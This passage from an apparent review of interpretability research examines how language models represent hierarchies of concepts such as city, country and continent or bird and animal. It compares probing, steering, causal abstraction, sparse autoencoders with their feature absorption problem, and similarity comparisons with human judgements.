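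The random directions show that pushing the hidden state by the same distance isn't enough, but they are a weak baseline because they are nearly orthogonal to the directions that affect the later layers. The classifier and the averages are stronger baselines.

In another control, Sakata and colleagues kept the maps and directions unchanged but gave every test item a wrong parent from the same level. Accuracy fell from between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the model, to at most 0.018. This shows that the method does more than distinguish cities from countries. Otherwise, the drop mostly follows from the original accuracy, because a method that picks the right parent 75% of the time can match a list of wrong parents at most 25% of the time, and far less often when there are many possible parents. Refitting the maps and directions on shuffled pairs would be more informative, because it would show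 how much accuracy the fitting can produce without a real hierarchy.

### Where reading and steering diverge

The gap between reading and steering on organisms in Qwen3 14B is part of a wider pattern. The table compares the smallest and largest of the four models on items all four had learned.

| Hierarchy | Llama 3.2 3B, read | Llama 3.2 3B, steered | Qwen3 14B, read | Qwen3 14B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
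| Places | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Research topics | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

Qwen3 14B has the largest gaps between reading accuracy and steering success, but on research topics steering mostly failed in every model. In two Llama models, training to follow instructions widened the gap slightly, lowering reading accuracy by 0.04–0.05 and steering success by 0.07–0.10.

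The size of the gap depends partly on the prompt. The figures above come from a multiple-choice prompt that lists the possible parents. With that prompt, none of the three methods could steer Qwen3 14B on organisms in more than about 15% of cases. With plain sentences such as "A panther is a", the best method succeeded in more than half.

Comparing layers gives a cleaner example of information that is readable but unused, because the model and the directions stay the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues read the parent from the hidden state at layer 12. Editing only layers 1–10 succeeded in 40% of cases, compared with 4% for layers 12–21 and 0.2% for layers 21–30. Tokyo's hidden state at layer 12 still contains the country, but changing it from that layer on makes almost no difference, probably because attention has already copied the needed information to later tokens.

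When researchers apply a map from one hierarchy to another, reading accuracy often stays fairly high, but steering success drops sharply and is close to zero for some pairs of hierarchies. With a single map for all hierarchies and levels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 on reading and 0.36 on steering, compared with 0.75 and 0.56 for separate maps. Reading the parent of "Tokyo" only requires the direction for "Japan" to match Tokyo's hidden state better than the directions for other countries do. Steering is more demanding because the later layers must also respond to that direction, and the directions they respond to seem to differ between, say, places and organisms.

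Sakata and colleagues argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape even though they lie in separate subspaces. They used persistent homology, which describes a cloud of points by recording how clusters merge and loops appear as a ball grows around each point. The average distance between the descriptions of two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a baseline such as nouns from film reviews. However, the nouns' vectors came straight from the model, while the hierarchies' vectors had gone through an inverse map, an average and a rescaling to length 1. This processing could make any two sets of vectors look alike. Processing vectors for randomly grouped items the same way would show how much of the similarity comes from the hierarchies.

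Probe accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well a model behaves. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover grammatical trees from the hidden states of 32 models, then tested whether models with more accurately recovered trees did better on a grammar test. The test consists of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and a model passes if it gives the acceptable one a higher probability. The structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in the models' scores, which isn't statistically significant, and two other probes did no better. The researchers also compared whether the probe found the link between a subject and its verb with whether the model preferred the right verb. These two results matched in only 40–60% of cases.

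Two of the probes did predict how well models match words like "himself" to the right noun. But a control probe that contained only information about word meanings predicted scores on another grammar test, so Agarwal and colleagues give little weight to isolated correlations like these.

The models may still use grammatical trees. Two models could rely on them equally, but one could store them in a form that a linear probe recovers more easily. The study also concerns grammar, and its findings may not hold for concepts. Still, a WordNet probe working better on one model than on another is not, by itself, a reason to expect the first model to answer questions about owls and birds more accurately.

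### Editing the country and asking about the continent

If a model stores geography as a chain of links from city to country to region to continent, changing Tokyo's country to France should also move Tokyo to Western Europe and Europe. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the link between Tokyo and its country, then asking for Tokyo's country, region and continent in separate prompts. Each prompt included worked examples to show which level to answer with.

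The new country determines which other answers should change. The table shows the success rates for places in Llama 3.1 8B, with examples that move Tokyo.

| Example of an edit | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan → China | 0.42 (should change) | 0.85 (should stay) | 0.85 (should stay) |
| Japan → Singapore | 0.32 (should change) | 0.55 (should change) | 0.85 (should stay) |
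| Japan → France | 0.30 (should change) | 0.56 (should change) | 0.63 (should change) |

In one fully successful edit, the researchers changed the model's representation to move the town of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco. The model then ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia as the town's region, and Africa above Asia as its continent, although the researchers had not edited those relations.

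In the last row, success rises from 0.30 for the country to 0.56 for the region and 0.63 for the continent. The researchers asked about the same places at every level, so for at least 26% of them the region changed and the country didn't. This is evidence against a simple account in which the model finds the continent by looking up the country, then the country's region, then the region's continent. If the model worked that way, the region and continent couldn't change unless the country did, so success would fall or stay level from country to continent. The rise is larger in Qwen3 14B, where the success rates are 0.02, 0.45 and 0.51.

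One explanation is that the direction for "France" also captures what French towns share with German and Spanish towns, including whatever the model represents about being in Europe. The edit could then push Tokyo towards Europe directly, without pushing it far enough to make it French. To test this, researchers could remove the component that the directions for European countries share and see whether the edit still changes the continent.

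A less rigid step-by-step process could also produce the pattern. If the edit left the model assigning 40% probability to Japan, 30% to France and 30% to other European countries, "Japan" would still be more likely than "France", but "Europe" would be more likely than "Asia". The results exclude only a version in which the model selects one country and then uses it to determine the continent.

The answers that should stay the same are harder to interpret, because an edit that does nothing also leaves them unchanged. The directions from simple averages preserved the region slightly more often than the relation maps did (87% against 85%), but changed the country in only 29% of cases. The more important measure is how often an edit both changes the country and keeps the region, which is between 27% and 42% for moves like Japan to China, based on the published rates. For moves like Japan to France,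 at most 30% of places can have changed at all three levels. In 86% of the failed edits across the five hierarchies, the model's top answer was the same before and after. Sakata and colleagues accordingly claim only that the effects agree with the hierarchy on average, and they leave the mechanism open.

### Causal abstraction

The edits above test one direction at a time. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a whole hypothesis about how a model reaches its answer. Researchers write the hypothesis as a small algorithm, then check whether changing a part of the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm.

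Take the question "Birds are daxable. Are owls daxable?", where "daxable" is an invented property. One hypothesis is that the model follows this algorithm:

1. Set K to true if the second thing is a kind of the first, and to false otherwise.
2. Answer "yes" if K is true and "no" if it is false.

An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs. The base is the question about owls, for which K is true, and the source is the same question about oaks, for which K is false. If we run the algorithm on the base but give K its value from the source, the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Researchers make the same change in the network by running it on both questions and copying the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds K from the source run into the base run. If the network then also answers "no", it matches the algorithm on this pair. The interchange intervention accuracy is the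 share of pairs on which the two match.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express the general condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't specify where the network holds each variable. Researchers therefore usually also require each variable to have its own separate part of the network.

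That part may be a combination of coordinates, such as their sum. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and the network answers "yes" when their sum is positive. The state is (5, −1) for the owl question and (2, −3) for the oak question, so the sums are 4 and −1. Copying only the first coordinate from oak to owl gives (2, −1), and copying only the second gives (5, −3). Both sums are still positive, so the answer stays "yes". If we copy the sum instead and keep the owl's difference of 6 between the coordinates, we get (2.5, −3.5), and the answer changes to "no". The network stores K in the sum, which becomes a single coordinate if we rotate the axes by 45°. Distributed alignment search searches for such rotations by adjusting the rotation until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts.

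### Property inheritance

Rodriguez and colleagues applied this method to the "daxable" questions in four models, with 1,281 kinds of object in 44 categories. Half the questions paired a category with one of its members. The other half paired a category with a non-member, and the researchers picked half of these non-members because they were similar to the category. In one similarity measure, based on human judgements, bees are more similar to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82).

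Without intervention, the models' answers followed the hierarchy in 79–90% of cases, and their tendency to answer "yes" correlated with the measure from human judgements at 0.59–0.68.

The researchers then looked for K. The search worked best around the last token of the second noun, in the early to middle layers. Swapping the part they found there gave the predicted answer in 80–85% of cases. To check that the search couldn't produce just any output, they also trained it to make the models favour the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no". These swaps always scored lower.

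A harder test used only the pairs on which similarity and the hierarchy conflict, such as birds with penguins and birds with bees. Accuracy fell to 63–67%. When similarity was measured from text, accuracy fell less, from 86–90% to 81–85%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle similarity with the hierarchy.

The drop could also have a simpler cause. If a model wrongly extends the property from birds to bees before any intervention, the part of its hidden state that encodes K will have the wrong value for bees, and the test will count a failure even if the search located that part perfectly. On the balanced questions, the swaps were almost exactly as accurate as the models' unedited answers. Both scored 0.85 for the larger Gemma model, and for the Llama model the swaps scored 0.80 and the unedited answers 0.79. The same comparison on the conflicting pairs would show whether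 the search found the wrong part of the hidden state or the right part with the wrong value.

Geiger and colleagues list three requirements for an internal state to count as a representation: it carries information about something, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can be wrong. If a model treats bees as birds and its internal K explains this error, K meets the third requirement. An internal state that follows the model's mistakes is therefore better evidence of a representation than one that follows only the correct answers.

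### When the map does the work

A rotation can only find information that the network stores linearly. Some networks store information in other ways, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But if the maps are unrestricted, passing the test no longer shows which algorithm the network uses. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, such maps can align any algorithm that solves a task with any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each hidden state retains enough information to identify the input, and that every output is reachable from some hidden state.

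In the running example, the hidden state for the owl question differs at least slightly from the hidden state for every other question. A flexible enough map can use that difference to identify the question, compute that an owl is a bird, and put the answer in a new coordinate labelled K. After the swap, the map has to turn its coordinates back into a hidden state, and it can produce one that leads the remaining layers to output "no". The swap succeeds, but it relies on knowledge about owls that is in the map.

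Trained maps can do this in practice too. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, they aligned it almost perfectly with language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. With linear maps, alignment in the largest model came close to perfect only after the model had been trained. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a simple map may miss what the network encodes, a complex one may find what isn't there, and no principle determines how much complexity to allow. Researchers who use probes face the same choice.

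One response is to test whether a map generalises. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names, and it failed on others. A map that has only memorised which animals are birds should likewise fail on new species, so a test of "is a" relations should hold out whole words. This isn't a complete safeguard, because the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

Geiger and colleagues argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps, and that such claims should be judged by how well they generalise and predict. They defend linear maps as a reasonable starting point, noting in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores one of these causal variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that they consider strong evidence of non-linear encoding, so linear maps may not remain the default.

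Linear maps can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. But a linear map can combine it with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Copying the combined coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb. They found spurious features like this in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

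The same could happen with a hierarchy. Suppose a model answers the "daxable" questions from similarity alone. The first coordinate of its hidden state records whether one thing is a kind of the other, but the model does not use it. The second records similarity, and the model answers "yes" when it is positive. The state is (10, 1) for the owl question and (−10, −1) for the oak question. If a researcher replaces the sum of the owl state's coordinates with the oak state's sum, −11, and keeps the owl state's difference, 9, the owl state becomes (−1, −10) and the answer changes to "no". The researcher might conclude that the model uses the hierarchy. But the second coordinate fell by 11, and 10 of that came from the first coordinate, which the model does not use. Copying only the first coordinate from oak to owl gives (−10, 1), and the answer stays "yes".

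In 2024, Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can succeed by activating a direction that is inactive on normal inputs, and Wu and colleagues replied that relying on such a direction isn't necessarily a problem. That reply applies less easily here, because the direction that changes the answer is active in normal use and belongs to a different concept. Sutter and colleagues conclude that success under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about what a model uses, even with linear maps. For the "daxable" questions, the pairs on which similarity and the hierarchy disagree provide a further check, because the imagined model would say "no" to penguins and "yes" to bees even without any change to its hidden state.

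## Finding concepts and sub-concepts with sparse autoencoders

Probes, relation maps and edits all start from named concepts, such as "bird" or "Japan", whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled hidden states. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few vectors in a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each vector represents. Ideally, the dictionary would contain vectors for both "animal" and "bird", but training often favours dictionaries in which the vector for the general concept misses some cases or is absent.

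### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first collect hidden states from one layer while the language model reads a large amount of text. The autoencoder then processes each hidden state h as follows:

1. The encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of f is the activation of one unit, called a latent. A latent fires if its activation is above 0.
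2. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's own vector and adds up the results, which gives the reconstruction ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.
3. The loss compares the reconstruction with the original and adds a penalty for activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (the sum of the activations)

Training adjusts both matrices to minimize the average loss. The penalty, with strength λ, keeps most latents inactive on any given token. Some designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents directly. TopK keeps only the k largest activations on each token, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch.

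The dictionary has many more latents than the hidden state has coordinates. Public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for hidden states with 2,304 coordinates. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly.

### Why the penalty works against general concepts

The vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily. If a bird's vector is the animal vector plus a refinement, as Park and colleagues propose, a faithful dictionary needs one latent for "animal" and another for the refinement, and both have to fire on "owl". But the sparsity penalty is lower when only one fires, so training favors using a single latent.

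Suppose (1, 0) is the animal direction and (0, 1) is whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. A dog has the hidden state (1, 1), any other animal has (1, 0), and everything else has (0, 0). Dogs make up 5% of tokens and other animals 20%. Here are two dictionaries for these hidden states:

| | Separate | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights, "animal" latent | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Encoder weights, "dog" latent | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
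| Decoder vector, "animal" latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Decoder vector, "dog" latent | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activations on a dog (animal, dog) | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Activations on another animal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Average sum of activations | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every hidden state perfectly. In the separate dictionary, the activations add up to 2 on a dog and 1 on any other animal, so the average is 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.30. In the absorbed dictionary, the "dog" latent's vector already includes the animal direction, so the "animal" latent can stay at zero on dogs. This lowers the average to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.25, so training favors the absorbed dictionary.

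Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this problem feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and proved that it lowers the loss. They also considered partial absorption, in which the "animal" latent fires on dogs with activation 1 − δ and the "dog" latent's vector makes up the difference. The average is then 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20, which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1, so training can move gradually towards full absorption. Many designs require every decoder vector to have length 1, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. With full absorption, the "dog" latent's activation must then be 1.41, and the average is 0.27, still below the 0.30 without absorption. TopK designs have a similar incentive, because silencing the "animal" latent on dogs leaves room for another latent to fire.

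In feature splitting, the general latent disappears. A small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation marks, while a larger one might have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Chanin and colleagues consider splitting less harmful than absorption, because researchers can usually find the more specific latents. Absorption is easier to miss. The "animal" latent in the example fires on owls, trout and salmon, so a researcher who reads those passages has no reason to suspect that it doesn't fire on dogs.

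### Absorption in language models

To measure absorption, researchers need to know every token on which a latent should fire. Chanin and colleagues used spelling, since "short" implies "starts with S" just as "dog" implies "animal". They prompted Gemma-2-2B to give the first letter of a word, trained a linear probe for each letter on the hidden states, and looked for the latents that best matched each probe.

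No autoencoder classified first letters as well as the probes did. In one autoencoder for layer 3, a latent appeared to detect words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. Its vector pointed only slightly in the S probe's direction (a cosine of 0.12), but it fired so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as the main S latent normally does. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". When the researchers first removed the S direction from its vector, switching it off had no significant effect. So the model used the information that "short" starts with S, which the autoencoder had represented as part of the "short" latent.

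The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if all the main latents for the letter are inactive and a single other latent clearly has the largest effect on the answer, so the rate probably underestimates absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They found more of it in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They measured splitting by counting the latents needed to classify a letter well.

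Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. Each letter was split over about three latents. They also found absorption among words related by meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

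These rates for first letters may not carry over to "is a" relations. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested WordNet families in Pythia-160m, but they use "absorption" for the reverse case, in which one parent latent replaces its children. Their theory concerns hidden states that contain k children of the same parent, each consisting of the parent's direction plus its own direction of length α. If each active latent costs λ, coding every child costs kλ, while coding only the parent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

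λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For two children and α = 0.5, this means λ > 0.5. For a single child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss, so we may learn little from the theory about a token like "dog", which names one animal.

For each family, the researchers compared how well the dictionary's vectors matched the parent's direction and the children's. On families not used to develop the measure, the results followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. None of 500 random regroupings of the children did as well, which suggests that the dictionary reflects real families. These results don't show that parents have latents of their own, because pushing a hidden state along a child's direction raised the parent category's score as much as pushing it along the parent's direction. The researchers also switched to this measure after finding that family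 size dominated the one they had preregistered.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder to remove the incentive for absorption. They put the latents in a fixed order and trained the first group to reconstruct the hidden state alone, the first two groups to reconstruct it together, and so on. Each of these sets is a dictionary nested inside the next, and the loss adds up their reconstruction errors. For Gemma-2-2B, the dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

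In the example, suppose the first group contains only the "animal" latent. If the latent doesn't fire on a dog, the group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it fires, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Unless λ is large, not firing would increase the error by more than it reduces the penalty, so the latent keeps firing on dogs.

| 40 active latents per token | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
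|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders have slightly worse reconstruction and take about 50% longer to train. The order of their latents doesn't show which narrow latent belongs under which broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that separate training runs may not produce the same latents.

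### A test with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) used data generated from a known tree of 20 concepts. Eleven were top-level concepts, and three of those had three children each. A child could be active only if its parent was, and two siblings were never active together. The vectors for parents and children were orthogonal, so a child's vector here corresponds to the refinement, such as what distinguishes dogs from other animals. The researchers varied the correlation between siblings' vectors from 0 to 0.9 and checked which autoencoders recovered the original vectors.

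Standard and BatchTopK autoencoders absorbed parent concepts into their children, although they preserved some of the similarity between siblings. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided absorption in some runs, but pushed siblings' vectors apart and failed to recover the concepts in two of the four runs shown for uncorrelated siblings.

Costa and colleagues' own design, MP-SAE, recovered everything at correlations of 0 and 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the similarity between siblings, and at 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but lost that similarity. MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the dictionary vector with the largest dot product with the hidden state, subtracts its contribution and repeats on the remainder. Suppose a dog's hidden state is (1, 0.8) and the dictionary contains an animal vector, (1, 0), and a dog vector, (0, 1). The algorithm picks the animal vector first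 because 1 is larger than 0.8. This leaves (0, 0.8), so it picks the dog vector next.

The remainder is always orthogonal to the vector just picked, which suits data whose parents and children are orthogonal. The test therefore shows that MP-SAE works when its main assumption holds. It is less clear whether that assumption holds in language models, since the right angles that Park and colleagues measured are weak evidence for it. Matching pursuit also doesn't prevent absorption in general. If the dictionary also contained (0.78, 0.62), which points in almost the same direction as the dog's hidden state, the algorithm would pick that vector first, leaving almost no remainder.

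Costa and colleagues' evidence from language comes from one four-layer model trained on children's stories. It covers reconstruction and overlap between vectors, not named concepts. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) later compared the designs on GPT-2 small. MP-SAE had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than TopK on both absorption and splitting, so its success on the synthetic tree didn't carry over to GPT-2 small. Costa and colleagues had presented MP-SAE as a way to study hierarchical structure, not as a superior autoencoder.

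Synthetic tests are still useful for ruling methods out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that a sparse autoencoder design that fails on synthetic data, where every concept is a direction by construction, is unlikely to work on a real model.

### Building the tree into the autoencoder

Other designs specify which latent is the parent of which. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), which builds on *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, each top-level latent has its own small dictionary of sub-latents. The autoencoder selects a few top-level latents, then a few sub-latents under each, and adds up their contributions, so a sub-latent can contribute only if its parent is active.

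This makes "dog" imply "animal" in the autoencoder, but firing together is poor evidence that two latents are related in meaning. Cao and colleagues found a latent that mainly responded to words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It also fired weakly on words like "Republican" and "Democrat", so a test based only on firing classified a latent for political words as its child. Another latent had no apparent meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so the test classified it as the parent of many others.

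They therefore added a second condition: they trained a probe to detect when the child latent fires, and required the decoder vectors of both parent and child to point in the probe's direction. Their Tree SAE produced more pairs that met both conditions than other designs, but they built it to satisfy these conditions, so this comparison favours it. It roughly matched Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, and many of its latents never fired.

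A tree allows only one parent per concept, but some concepts, such as "dog", have two in WordNet. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) allow several. They compare whole sets of possible parents and keep a set only if its members fire when the child does, together resemble the child's contribution, and leave something for the child to add. They then return to the parents the part of the child's vector that matches them. In the two-feature example, this would split the "dog" latent's vector (1, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), return the first part to "animal" and undo the absorption. However, a fully absorbed parent never fires on the child, so it would fail the first requirement and the method would miss it. The same problem affects any method that finds hierarchies by looking for latents that fire together. Chanin and colleagues suggest looking instead for the traces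 that absorption leaves, such as the −1 in the "animal" latent's encoder weights.

Two other 2026 proposals change the training without adding a tree, and both report less absorption. *C²R* encourages the autoencoder to choose latents consistently across samples, and *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* disrupts patterns of words occurring together in the training text.

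These designs are difficult to compare because researchers haven't agreed on the criteria a good hierarchy of latents should meet, as Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* In tests on image data, they found that the latents were a reasonable basis for hierarchies but that good structure was still hard to obtain.

### Missing parents and imposed parents

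A missing or incomplete "animal" latent is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept. In the two-feature example, the hidden states are the same whichever dictionary the autoencoder learns, and a dog's hidden state contains the animal direction at full strength. Researchers can check a real model by training a linear "animal" probe on data without dogs, then testing it on dogs. If the probe classifies dogs as animals but the latent doesn't activate on them, the gap comes from the autoencoder. If the probe fails too, the model may not represent dogs as animals in a linear form.

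If researchers do find an "animal" latent, it is better evidence because the autoencoder was trained without labels. But they pick it from tens of thousands of latents because it seems to fit, so they should score it on words they didn't use to choose it.

The design can also create a parent latent for concepts that the model barely treats as similar. Suppose birds, mammals and fish are equally common, their vectors have length 1, and any two of them have a cosine of only 0.1. If the first group of a Matryoshka autoencoder has room for one latent, a vector equally close to all three can explain 40% of the squared length on average, while the bird vector can explain 34%. Leaving aside any sparsity penalty, the autoencoder would therefore learn an "animal" latent. In designs with a built-in tree, a child latent never fires without its parent, regardless of how the model represents the concepts.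 Training the same design on an untrained model's hidden states would show how much of the hierarchy comes from the design.

Absorption can also mislead researchers who test whether the model uses a parent concept. If they switch off the absorbed "animal" latent, answers about owls may change while answers about dogs stay the same. But the edit never removed the animal direction from the hidden states for dogs, so the unchanged answers are not evidence against the model using "animal" for dogs.

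## Comparing similarities with human concepts and across models

A model could lack a separate vector for "animal" and still represent owls as more like trout than like oaks. Some researchers therefore measure how similar a model's vectors are for every pair of concepts, rank the pairs by similarity, and check whether people's similarity judgments or other models' vectors give the same ranking.

### Representational similarity analysis

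Neuroscientists introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. To compare two systems directly, researchers would have to match each coordinate of one with a coordinate of the other, which is difficult for two brains and no easier for Llama and Gemma. As *Representational geometry* explains, comparing tables of similarities avoids this problem. Here is an invented example with four concepts, which form six pairs:

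| Pair | Human rating | Rank | Model cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl–canary | 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| owl–trout | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| canary–trout | 4 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| owl–oak | 3 | 4 | 0.35 | 2 |
| canary–oak | 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| trout–oak | 1 | 6 | 0.10 | 6 |

The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation. With n pairs and a difference d between the two ranks of each pair, it is

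1 − 6 × (the sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Two pairs differ by 2 ranks and the others match, so the squared differences sum to 8 and the rank correlation is 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Rotating the model's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the correlation, but using a different inner product can.

The correlation is still 0.77 if we swap the model's vectors for "trout" and "oak". Of the 24 ways to assign the four vectors to the four words, the original and this swap give the highest correlation, so the p-value is 2/24, or about 0.08. A shuffled control should reassign whole vectors in this way instead of shuffling the six pairwise similarities, because each concept affects three of them.

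### Category boundaries and typicality

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with data from three psychology studies of the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch. The models had between 300 million and 72 billion parameters. The data covers 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

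To test category boundaries, the researchers used k-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters without using labels. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. The models' input vectors scored 0.45 on average, and their best layers scored about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors, came close to the best results of recent models, so this much agreement doesn't require a large language model.

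For each model, Shani and colleagues used the layer that best matched the human categories, which favours models with more layers. This may explain part of the rise from 0.45 to 0.55, but not the initial 0.45.

The results were much weaker for typicality, which definitions based on sets of words leave out. The researchers tested whether typical items such as "robin" have a higher cosine similarity to the category name, "bird", than atypical ones do. Using input vectors, the correlation between these similarities and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models trained to predict the next token. It was generally even lower at the layers with the best clusters. But the vector for the word "bird" may be a poor substitute for a prototype, since it also reflects how people use that word. The average of the vectors for many birds would be closer to what prototype theory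 describes.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They scored each grouping by the information needed to specify its items plus the average squared distance of items from their cluster's centre. The k-means clusters always scored better than the human categories. But k-means works by reducing that distance, while people formed their categories without seeing the vectors. Human categories would probably score worse even if a model's concepts were very similar to ours.

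### Concepts derived from definitions

A word such as "bat" has several meanings, which makes its vector hard to compare with a human concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided this by giving models a definition and asking for the word. Their main model was LLaMA3-70B, and most of their analyses used THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. After 24 examples of the task, the model named the right object 89% of the time. The researchers used the second-to-last layer's hidden state just before the answer as the concept's vector.

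The table compares these vectors with FastText, a set of word vectors that don't depend on context.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity ratings for 999 word pairs (rank correlation) | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Category of an object, 23 options | 90.6% | 77.9% |

In the odd-one-out test, people saw three pictures and chose the object that didn't belong. Guessing would match their choice 33.3% of the time. Because people disagree, even a perfect model of their choices couldn't score 100%, and Xu and colleagues estimate this noise ceiling at 67.7%. LLaMA3-70B scored about 56% of the way from guessing to the ceiling, compared with 30% for FastText. LLaMA3-70B did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

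The vectors also predicted how people rate things on particular features, such as the size of animals. Across 52 category-feature pairs, the median correlation was 0.82.

These results look much more human-like than those of Shani and colleagues, but the model received more information because its prompt contained a definition of each object. A definition of "owl" will often contain the word "bird", so some of the 90.6% may come from the category name being in the prompt. FastText received only the object's name. Averaging the FastText vectors of all the words in the definition would make the comparison fairer, as would removing category names from the definitions.

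### Associations such as "beautiful" and "soft"

People also associate concepts in ways that have little to do with categories. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) used a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. The paper analysed 32 scales, and an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

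For each scale, the researchers took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one hidden state from the other and averaged the differences to get an axis. They then measured how far each of the 360 words lay along it. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, these positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to over 0.8. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

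The angles between axes also matched the survey. If people tend to rate beautiful things as soft, the axes for beauty and softness tend to point in similar directions. Three dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the axes in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. If all 32 axes had been orthogonal, the figure would have been 3/32, or about 9%.

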